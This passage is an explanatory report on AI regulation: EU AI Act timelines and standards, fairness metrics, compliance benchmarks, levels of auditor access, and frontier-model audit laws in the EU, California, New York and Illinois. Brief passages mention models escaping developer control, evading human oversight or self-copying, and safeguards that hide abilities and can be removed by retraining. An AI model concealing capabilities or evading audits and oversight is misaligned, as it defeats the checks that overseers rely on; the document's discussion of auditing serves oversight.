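The high-risk duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the duties only once standards or other support were ready, with a final deadline that would apply even if they were not. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The resulting law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

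| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, and a duty concerning staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, notified bodies, national authorities and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot |
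| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material, and marking of AI-generated content by systems sold before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | The duties for Annex III systems, including hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

For now, the AI Act does not require the vendor to test the ranking model or keep a technical file. The vendor must avoid the prohibited practices, so it cannot add a feature that reads candidates' emotions from their faces. It must also support its staff's understanding of AI. The Digital Omnibus weakened this duty by removing the need to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. If the vendor adds a chatbot that interviews candidates, the chatbot must be recognisable as AI. Article 43, on conformity assessment, was not postponed, but it has no practical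 effect until the requirements that the vendor would assess are in force.

The duties will apply to a high-risk system first sold before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The same exemption covers further copies of the same type and model, according to the European Union's amending regulation. A vendor could therefore sell its first copy in November 2027 and keep selling the unchanged product for years without a conformity assessment. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but there is no such deadline for systems that only private employers use.

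A ranking model soon becomes outdated, so the vendor will want to retrain it. It is unclear whether training the same model on another year's applications changes its "design". If retraining counts as a design change, most hiring tools will soon lose the exemption. Otherwise, a vendor that hurries to market will have a lasting advantage over one that starts in 2028.

Some other changes narrow the Act's scope. Machinery moves out of the main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent AI rules into machinery law by August 2028. The Commission may also limit particular duties for other products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well.

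Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. She is right that the vendor will have almost the same duties in 2027 as it would have had in 2026. It is less clear that these duties are excessive, since a careful vendor would do most of this work anyway and the law lets it set its own limits. For a small company, the greater burden may be uncertainty about what "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" mean.

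The extra time will help only if the standards and authorities are ready when it ends. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

### The dispute over self-assessment

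Critics of the Act object that it lets providers judge themselves. The provider decides which risks matter, sets the thresholds, runs the tests and signs the declaration. It also profits if the model passes, while a mistake harms the applicants. Metzinger objected to the 2019 guidelines that a trustworthy process is of little use in an untrustworthy company. His objection also applies to the Act, although a company that lies to an authority can now be fined.

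The argument for self-assessment comes from product safety law. Manufacturers of many toys and electrical goods assess their own products and add the CE marking. They know the products best, and outside certification of everything would be slow and expensive. Authorities inspect goods on sale and can remove dangerous ones. Recital 125 applies this reasoning to AI. Certifiers have little experience with systems whose main risks are to rights rather than physical safety, so outside assessment should be limited "at least in an initial phase".

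The comparison with toys is weaker than it looks. EU law limits how much lead can leach out of a toy, so a manufacturer and an inspector can run the same test and agree on the result. There is no such limit for bias in hiring. Bias is also harder to notice. Parents tend to notice when a toy injures their child, but a rejected applicant sees only a rejection email and would need to compare hundreds of applications to find a pattern of bias.

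Market surveillance is therefore more important for AI than for toys, but it may be less effective. Member states had to designate their authorities by August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, but the EU cited delays in doing so as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. New York's experience is also discouraging, because the city's agency waited for complaints and received very few. European authorities will have much stronger powers, including access to training data, but those powers will matter little if the authorities also wait for complaints. They could instead pick hiring tools from the database and test them with pairs of résumés.

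Outside assessors would not necessarily do better. The platforms' auditors adopted their clients' definitions and left out important obligations, though a notified body would at least have to examine the system before anyone used it. Qualified assessors are also scarce, so requiring one for every hiring tool in 2027 might lead to long delays or rushed certificates.

Article 43(6) of the Act allows the Commission to extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III systems without a new law from Parliament. The Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Hiring systems would be a sensible place to start, since similar products affect many applicants and an assessor can test them cheaply. But the Commission will need evidence of how self-assessment performs, and vendors of hiring systems don't have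 to complete a self-assessment before December 2027.

### A role for civil society

Another answer to self-assessment is to involve people with no commercial interest in the result. During the negotiations, more than a hundred civil society organisations called for impact assessments by deployers and a right for public-interest groups to complain. The European Parliament adopted part of this in its 2023 version of the Act, which would have required all deployers of high-risk systems, except those in critical infrastructure, to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Larger deployers would also have had to involve representatives of the affected groups as far as possible and give bodies such as equality authorities and consumer agencies six weeks to respond.

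The final Act narrowed the assessment to public services, credit and insurance, and moved the consultation into Recital 96, which says only that deployers could involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society where appropriate. An organisation can still complain to an authority, and civil society has seats on a forum that advises the Commission, but neither gives a campaign group the right to see a technical file or test a system.

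A stronger proposal would give accredited organisations some of the powers that equality bodies have, such as the right to request a test when they can show grounds for suspicion. The Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers access to platforms' data for research on systemic risks. Raji and colleagues, in *Outsider Oversight*, concluded from other industries that audits would not produce accountability unless institutions were designed to let third parties take part effectively. Groups that advise rejected applicants may also hear of a pattern long before an authority does.

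Companies would reasonably worry about trade secrets and about campaigners who have already made up their minds. Both problems are manageable if the authority runs the test and the organisation only helps choose what to test. Funding is a harder problem, because few charities can afford the engineers they would need to make use of the right, and money from the companies would bring back the conflict of interest.

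Trade unions are better funded. From December 2027, employers will also have to inform workers' representatives before using a hiring tool or another Annex III system at work. Article 2(11) of the Act allows member states to adopt rules on employers' use of AI that give workers more protection. A country could therefore let unions commission audits of an employer's AI systems. Such a law would clearly help staff whom software ranks for promotion, but it is less certain that job applicants would count as workers.

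## Technical standards and the choice of tests

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so somebody has to decide which test to run and what result is good enough. NIST leaves both choices to the organisation, and Canada's bill would have left them to the company unless the cabinet made regulations. The EU has asked CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are the national standards bodies of European countries, to write technical standards that fill in the detail.

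The AI Act follows an approach the EU has used to regulate products since 1985, in which legislation states "essential requirements" and standards describe how to meet them. Legislators could hardly have written a suitable test for everything the Act covers, from hiring software to border control, or kept each test up to date.

### How a standard gains legal weight

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explained how a standard acquires legal effect:

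1. The Commission asks for standards on particular subjects.
2. Experts in JTC 21, whom the national bodies appoint, write a draft. Commission officials attend as observers.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment.
4. CEN and CENELEC approve and publish the standard.
5. The Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

A standard becomes a harmonised standard, with a "presumption of conformity", only after the fifth step. A provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The vendor of the applicant-ranking model could prove compliance in another way, but it would have to persuade the authorities that its method was as good. If the vendor follows the standard, an authority that disputes its compliance has to explain why.

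The presumption of conformity covers only the subject of the standard. A vendor that follows a quality management standard cannot rely on the presumption when an authority asks about biased training data.

If the standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, which carry the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps publish guidance to fill the gaps, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

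### One standard in force and many drafts

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced an earlier request from May 2023. It covered ten subjects and set a deadline only ten weeks later, on 31 August 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures they adopted that October to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the final vote. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members feared this would undermine consensus.

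The first standard to be approved was EN 18286, on quality management. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports that the draft drew 1,288 comments and failed its first vote in January 2026 because too few countries voted for it, and those that did had too small a share of the population. CEN and CENELEC approved a revised version in June. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the Commission cited it on 14 October 2026.

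The table combines ETUC's descriptions with Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 list of the committee's main projects. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Standard | What it offers the vendor | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Procedures for developing, documenting and maintaining AI systems | In force |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Methods for judging whether safeguards bring risk to an acceptable level | Draft |
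| Bias | prEN 18283 | Ways to measure and treat unintended bias | Draft |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Metrics for representativeness, completeness and correctness | Draft |
| Logs, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, in three parts | Requirements for records, instructions and supervision by recruiters | Draft |
| Accuracy and robustness | A separate draft in February 2026 | Requirements and guidance | Not on the July list |
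| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Specifications for resisting attacks | Draft |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | A framework for the assessment before sale | Draft |

The other standards were still in development in October 2026, so the vendor can follow a recognised standard for quality management but has none for testing its model.

### Metrics without pass marks

Some of the drafts do contain metrics. The draft on datasets, for instance, defines how to measure whether data are representative. If women made up half of all applicants but only 30% of the ranking model's training records, such a metric would show the gap, though not that recruiters had preferred the men.

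A standard can also name a metric without setting a pass mark, and ETUC's descriptions mention no minimum result for any of the drafts. The Commission's request does little to require one. On accuracy, it calls for standards that require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" their metrics and levels, which leaves the choice to the provider. Standards may set metrics and levels for particular kinds of system "where justified", so the committee could write a test for hiring tools but does not have to.

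The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards makes the committee's task harder. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible, so a bias standard that let every vendor pick its own measure would be too loose. But a standard should also avoid interpreting the law, and a limit on how far women may rank below men comes close to interpreting discrimination law. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of its main complaints was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

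### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can already obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The certificate covers a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its work on AI. To get it, a company must set objectives, assess risks and the effects on people, carry out internal audits and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor reads the records and interviews staff.

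The auditor would not have to run the model, so a vendor that recorded an impact ratio of 0.65 for women and decided to accept it might still get the certificate. An employer that sees the certificate learns that the vendor has a procedure for dealing with bias, but not how much bias remains.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds to the general international rules for bodies that certify management systems. It covers, for example, what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. This should make it harder to sell a certificate after a brief look at the paperwork, but the audit is still not a test of the product.

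An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not satisfy the AI Act. The Commission considered the standard for Article 17, on quality management, and rejected it because its objective and understanding of risk differ from the Act's. ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's own objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. A biased ranking model is therefore a risk to the vendor under the ISO definition if customers might leave or sue, but under the Act it is a risk to applicants even if no customer ever notices the bias.

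BSI (2026), the British standards body, likewise told companies that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the older quality standard ISO 9001 matches the duties in Article 17. Buyers could easily miss this because CEN and CENELEC have also been preparing to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, with no plan to harmonise it under the Act.

### Why a law cannot simply demand fairness

Better drafting would not remove every difficulty, because common measures of fairness can conflict mathematically. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017):

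*FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)*

For the ranking model, the symbols have these meanings within a group of applicants:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of applicants who are suitable for the job.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected applicants who are suitable.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of suitable applicants whom the model rejects.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the model selects.

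The formula follows from counting people. Suitable people whom the model selects make up a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, the model also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable people. Multiplying these two numbers gives the share of the whole group that is unsuitable but selected. Dividing the result by 1 − *p* gives the share of unsuitable people who are selected.

Suppose the model has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 in both group A and group B. In each group, 80% of the applicants it selects are suitable, and it selects 80% of the suitable applicants. But the base rate of suitability is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B.

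*Group A: FPR = 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20*

*Group B: FPR = 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05*

An unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as an unsuitable applicant from group B. The vendor cannot remove this difference while keeping the other two measures equal. The conflict disappears only in special cases, such as when the groups have equal base rates or the model never selects an unsuitable person.

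With 1,000 applicants in each group, the vendor could keep group A's results the same and change how many people it selects from group B. The last row assumes the best case, in which the model finds every suitable applicant in group B.

| Group and aim | Suitable people selected | Unsuitable people selected | PPV | FPR | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
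| Group B, same PPV and FNR as A | 160 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Group B, same FPR and FNR as A | 160 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Group B, same selection rate as A | 200 of 200 | 300 of 800 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

An employer might prefer the first of the three options for group B, because a recommendation then means the same for everyone. But its impact ratio of 0.4 is far below the four-fifths (0.8) that US agencies use as a guide. Equal selection rates make more sense to someone who suspects the base rates are wrong, for instance because recruiters overlooked good candidates from group B. Evidence can help settle whether the base rates are accurate, but deciding which kind of mistake matters most, and who should bear it, is a value judgement.

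The same conflict arose over COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants higher risk. The developer replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both findings could be true because recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups.

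Legislators can still choose a measure, as New York did with selection rates, but they cannot simply require a model to be "fair" and expect an engineer to work out what that means.

### Turning the Act into benchmarks

Researchers have tried to supply tests without waiting for the committee. The best-known attempt is COMPL-AI, which Philipp Guldimann and colleagues at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI published in October 2024. It derives 18 technical requirements for large language models from six of the seven principles in the Act's preamble, leaving out accountability, and matches them with 27 benchmarks, most of which other researchers had already developed. In one fairness test, a model predicts from a short profile whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and the software checks whether the answers differ by sex.

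The team tested 12 models and scored them from 0 to 1 on each requirement. None did well on everything, and the main weaknesses were in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. Reuters reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.46 for avoiding discriminatory output, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had the highest average, 0.89.

COMPL-AI showed that it is possible to turn a legal phrase into a repeatable measurement. But the scores do not show whether a model complies with the law, because the researchers chose the benchmarks and no authority has decided that 0.46 breaks the law or that 0.89 complies. COMPL-AI also found that some requirements, such as explainability, lacked good tests. The results describe general language models, all since superseded, rather than products, so ranking software built on a model with a high fairness score could still be biased.

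*Bench-2-CoP* (2025), by Matteo Prandi and colleagues, sorted about 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that matter under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. More than half of the questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI autonomously. A regulator that assembled its tests from popular benchmarks would therefore leave these capabilities untested.

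### Who should make the choice

The strongest reason to be wary of standards bodies is that some of their technical choices are also political. *La légitimité de la standardisation de l'équité* (De Cooman, 2025) distinguishes standardising fair procedures from standardising fair outcomes. A committee of engineers is well placed to specify how a vendor should log its tests, but it has no special authority to choose among the three rows for group B.

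Outsiders also find it hard to see who is deciding. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the committee published neither minutes nor a list of participants. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle of standardisation and part of the participants' code of conduct. Under the same code, however, participants are not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they pass on information missing from the official minutes. Even the committee's internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer.

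The group also says that a few large technology companies dominate the work. The Commission cites a 2025 survey in which more than half of the experts came from civil society, public authorities and universities or described themselves as independent. But only 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered, and an "independent" expert may have clients. The survey also doesn't measure how much time each person can spend, and a large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for years. Consumer groups and unions receive EU grants for standards work, about €1.4 million a year for the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC, but this money has to cover every industry, not only AI. Outsiders cannot check either side's claim while the experts' affiliations are secret.

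Access to finished standards used to be another problem, because standards bodies sell them. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing them. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes that the court did not decide whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission maintains that it does not, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

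In their defence, the companies that build AI know how to test it, and they will have to use the standards. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance. The committee is also partly supervised, since the Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object after citation. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (25 November 2026) found no maladministration and described the Commission's review as meaningful, but suggested ways to make the process more open.

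Defenders also argue that a committee can revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law, but experience with the AI Act so far offers little support for this. Almost 41 months passed between the first request and the citation of EN 18286, longer than the EU took to negotiate and adopt the Act. The Digital Omnibus went from proposal to law in about eight months. Revising a standard may be quicker than writing the first one, but nobody has yet tried it under the Act.

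It would make sense for JTC 21 to define how to calculate each measure of fairness, how large a sample must be and how to handle missing data. The Commission, or preferably the legislature, could then decide which measure applies to hiring and what result is unacceptable. The Commission could legally do this through common specifications, though a provider could still depart from them if it showed that its own solution was at least equivalent.

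The Commission has since proposed replacing the EU's general law on standardisation. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, and says it includes new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal, so it will probably come too late to affect how JTC 21 writes the first set of AI standards.

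## Outside auditors' access and the audit laws for the most capable models

An outside auditor needs access to a model to run the tests that a technical standard can specify. Since about 2020, researchers have studied how much access auditors need. The question now also matters for laws on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose models. The applicant-ranking model is far too small for these laws to cover, but it can illustrate what each kind of access reveals.

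### Research on internal and outside audits

The computer scientist Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, designed a procedure for first-party audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), borrowing from industries such as aerospace and finance. A company's own auditors define the scope, map the people involved, collect documents, test the system and then weigh the remaining risks before release. Lawmakers have since relied on first-party checks, most clearly in the AI Act.

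Two years later, in *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and a different group of colleagues examined third-party audits and found weaknesses in five areas of algorithmic auditing: scope, independence, access, professionalism, and disclosure of methods and results. The mandatory audits in New York and under the Digital Services Act have since had several of the same problems.

Also in 2022, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Joy Buolamwini studied auditors in *Who Audits the Auditors?* They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations working on or near algorithmic audits, received 152 answers to an anonymous survey and interviewed 10 industry leaders. They recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, a role for people whom a system might harm, and some form of accreditation for auditors. Legislators have since adopted some of these recommendations,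 but accreditation for auditors of frontier models was still a proposal in January 2026.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on evaluation techniques and sorted the techniques by the access each one needs. At the time, outside auditors of leading proprietary models could generally submit queries and read limited documentation, but not examine the models' internals. Casper and colleagues concluded that this was too little access for a rigorous audit, and that readers cannot interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had.

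### What each level of access can show

| Access | What the auditor can do | A claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Submit inputs and record outputs | The ranking model scores the same résumé lower under a woman's name | Why it does so, and whether it has faults the auditor did not think to test |
| Some internals ("grey-box") | Also see, for example, the probabilities behind an output | The model came close to giving a different answer | Most of how the model works |
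| All internals ("white-box") | Examine the model's parameters and calculations, and retrain it | A determined search, including retraining, found no hidden dangerous ability | Whether the developer acted responsibly |
| Data, documents and staff ("outside-the-box") | Read training data, records and internal test results, and interview employees | The bias came from recruiters' past invitations, and the vendor knew | How the model behaves, unless the auditor also tests it |

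#### Queries

Queries can produce strong evidence of a fault. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts with a presumption and checks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. For example, an auditor might give the ranking model 100 pairs of résumés that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and find that the man's résumé scores higher in 62 pairs. If the names had no effect on the scores, the chance of 62 or more would be about 1%, so the auditor could reasonably reject the presumption that the model is unbiased.

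Auditors with the same access can reach different verdicts depending on who bears the burden of proof and how many queries they run. Suppose instead that the man's résumé scores higher in 52 of 100 pairs. An auditor who presumes the model to be fair cannot show bias. But a stricter rule might presume that the model favours men in at least 55% of pairs until the vendor proves otherwise. The vendor would then fail, because a model with a true rate of 55% would give 52 or fewer about 31% of the time, well above the usual limit of 5%. If the result were 520 of 1,000 pairs, that probability would fall to about 3%, and the vendor would pass.

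An auditor who queries a system can also reuse the test on different models, does not need to see trade secrets, and can attribute the result to the system itself rather than to a document about it. For these reasons, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* recommends query access as the minimum for every audit.

It is much harder to show by querying that a rare fault does not exist. If an auditor tries *n* randomly chosen inputs and none causes a failure, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible (at 95% confidence) is given by:

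*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

A model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure might still fail once in every 1,000 uses. An attacker will also choose inputs deliberately rather than at random. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without removing the underlying fault.

#### Internals

An auditor with full access to a model's internals can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use this to search methodically for inputs that make the model fail. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to check for dangerous abilities that its safeguards hide. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which retraining on a few harmful examples almost entirely removed such safeguards. An auditor who only sends queries may see the model refuse and not discover that it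 is able to comply.

A language model might, for example, flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who can only query the model is limited to collecting conversations in which it does or does not do this. With access to the internals, the auditor can check whether the model represents the user's politics at all. If the auditor finds no trace of this information, that is better evidence that the model will not adapt its answers to it. In 2024 such methods were still imperfect, and researchers had not fully explained any large model.

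#### Data, documents and staff

Querying a model cannot settle claims about its developer, such as whether the developer ran the tests it promised or ignored a bad result. Documents can help settle these claims, and they also save time, because an auditor who knows what the developer has already tested can concentrate on what it missed. Query access and the training records would probably reveal most of what matters about the ranking model, but an auditor would have good reason to want all four kinds of access to a frontier model that might help someone make a weapon.

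### Trade secrets and leaks

Developers object that each additional person with access could leak the model or reveal how they built it. A competitor could use a stolen model to catch up, and a criminal could remove its safeguards. Google told EU legislators in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was right that source code reveals little about how a trained model performs, but its argument does not address claims about how a company developed its model.

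There are several ways to reduce the risk:

- The auditor works through an interface that runs tests on the model's internals without letting anyone copy its parameters.
- The auditor develops the tests on a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs them on the real ones.
- The auditor works in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
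- Contracts and professional rules punish leaks, as they do for financial auditors.

A skilled auditor might reconstruct part of a model from the results an interface returns, so someone has to settle disputes over particular requests. A secure room costs more and slows the work. But developers already trust many employees with the same secrets, and those employees can leave for a competitor. Security is therefore a better reason to set strict conditions on access than to refuse it.

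### The EU's Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It does not require an outside evaluator, whereas Canada's amended AIDA would have required an outside assessment of general-purpose systems.

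Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help providers comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and providers may demonstrate compliance in other ways. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a provider complies with the Act.

A signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, in which it defines levels of risk, decides which are acceptable and describes the safeguards it would need at each level. It must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators assess the model, unless it is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

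The Code's examples of adequate access include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. This is close to what Casper and colleagues wanted, and more than outside evaluators usually had in 2024. But the two exceptions could weaken this access, because qualified evaluators are scarce and the company is the first to judge whether either exception applies.

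The evaluators assess the model, but the company must assess its own framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is failing. Under the Code, this review covers whether the framework suits the risks ("adequacy") and whether the company has followed it ("adherence").

The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can therefore challenge a company's self-assessment, though it has had this power for only a few months.

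### California and New York drop the audit

California's legislature first tried to require outside audits in 2024, in a bill called SB 1047. The bill would also have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the legislature passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, and then comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes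 its developer's control. Discrimination by a hiring model would not qualify, even if it affected thousands of people.

The final version of SB 53 does not require audits. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. These would have started only in 2030, so that enough auditors could enter the field.

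The legislature also shortened a disclosure rule that would have helped readers judge voluntary evaluations. The July text required a developer to publish how much access it gave outside assessors before release, how long they had, and what limits it placed on their work or on what they could reveal. The final law requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer could therefore report that outsiders tested its model without making clear that they had only a week and could do no more than send it queries.

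New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It began as a stricter law than California's SB 53, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March 2026 copied much of the California law. New York dropped a requirement for an annual independent audit and a ban on deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley attributes both cuts to the March amendments, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators had removed the audit requirement earlier.

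The RAISE Act differs from SB 53 in a few useful ways. A developer must describe its framework "in detail" (New York State Senate, 2026) and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator will receive the reports and can write further rules on reporting and publication. The office might use this power to require the details about evaluators' access that California's law does not require. The power is less likely to extend to ordering audits.

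### Illinois requires one

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The first audits are due in 2028. The law covers the same large developers as the California and New York laws and requires a similar framework.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the developer to hire a third party every year to examine whether it has complied with the section on frameworks. Under that section, the developer must follow its own framework, so the auditor has to check the company's conduct against its published commitments. The auditor also checks the required reports on new models and assesses internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out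 the framework.

The auditor must have experience with specialists in the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Unlike the Digital Services Act, the Illinois law does not limit how many years in a row a developer can use the same auditor, so an auditor may hesitate to offend a client that could keep hiring it for years.

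The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Companies had pressed for such protections. Local radio station Rewind 93.5 reports that amendments on confidential information, auditors' qualifications and the content of audits responded to concerns from Anthropic and others.

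It is unclear whether "materials" include the model itself. An auditor could argue that checking a commitment about the model's safeguards requires testing the model, while the developer could reply that its own test reports are enough. The law does not mention querying the model, inspecting its internals or retraining it, so the auditor's access may depend on its contract with the developer.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material departures and describe the methods and the information reviewed. This meets Casper and colleagues' demand that auditors disclose their access. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

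The state also receives the redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The law exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some. But if a developer redacts the most worrying finding as a trade secret, the attorney general may have to go to court to see it.

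The table compares the four sets of rules.

| Rules | What an outsider must examine | Criteria | Who examines | Guaranteed access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The model's systemic risks | The Code's evaluation rules and the company's own limits on acceptable risk | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | "Adequate" access, which can include internals |
| California SB 53 | Nothing | The company's own framework, which it must follow | No outside auditor | None |
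| New York RAISE Act | Nothing | The company's own framework, which it must follow | No outside auditor | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company's compliance | The law's requirements and the company's own framework | An independent auditor whom the company chooses | Necessary documents; access to the model is unclear |

### Checking promises

Suppose two developers test whether their models help untrained people carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. Developer A has promised in its framework not to release a model if more than 5% of participants succeed. When 7% succeed, it releases the model anyway, with some extra filters. Developer B has promised only to "take test results into account". When 20% succeed, it holds a meeting about the result and then releases the model.

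An Illinois auditor would have to report a material departure by developer A, which could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Developer B might receive a clean report even though its model is more dangerous. Both audits would be accurate, because they measure whether each company did what it said it would do.

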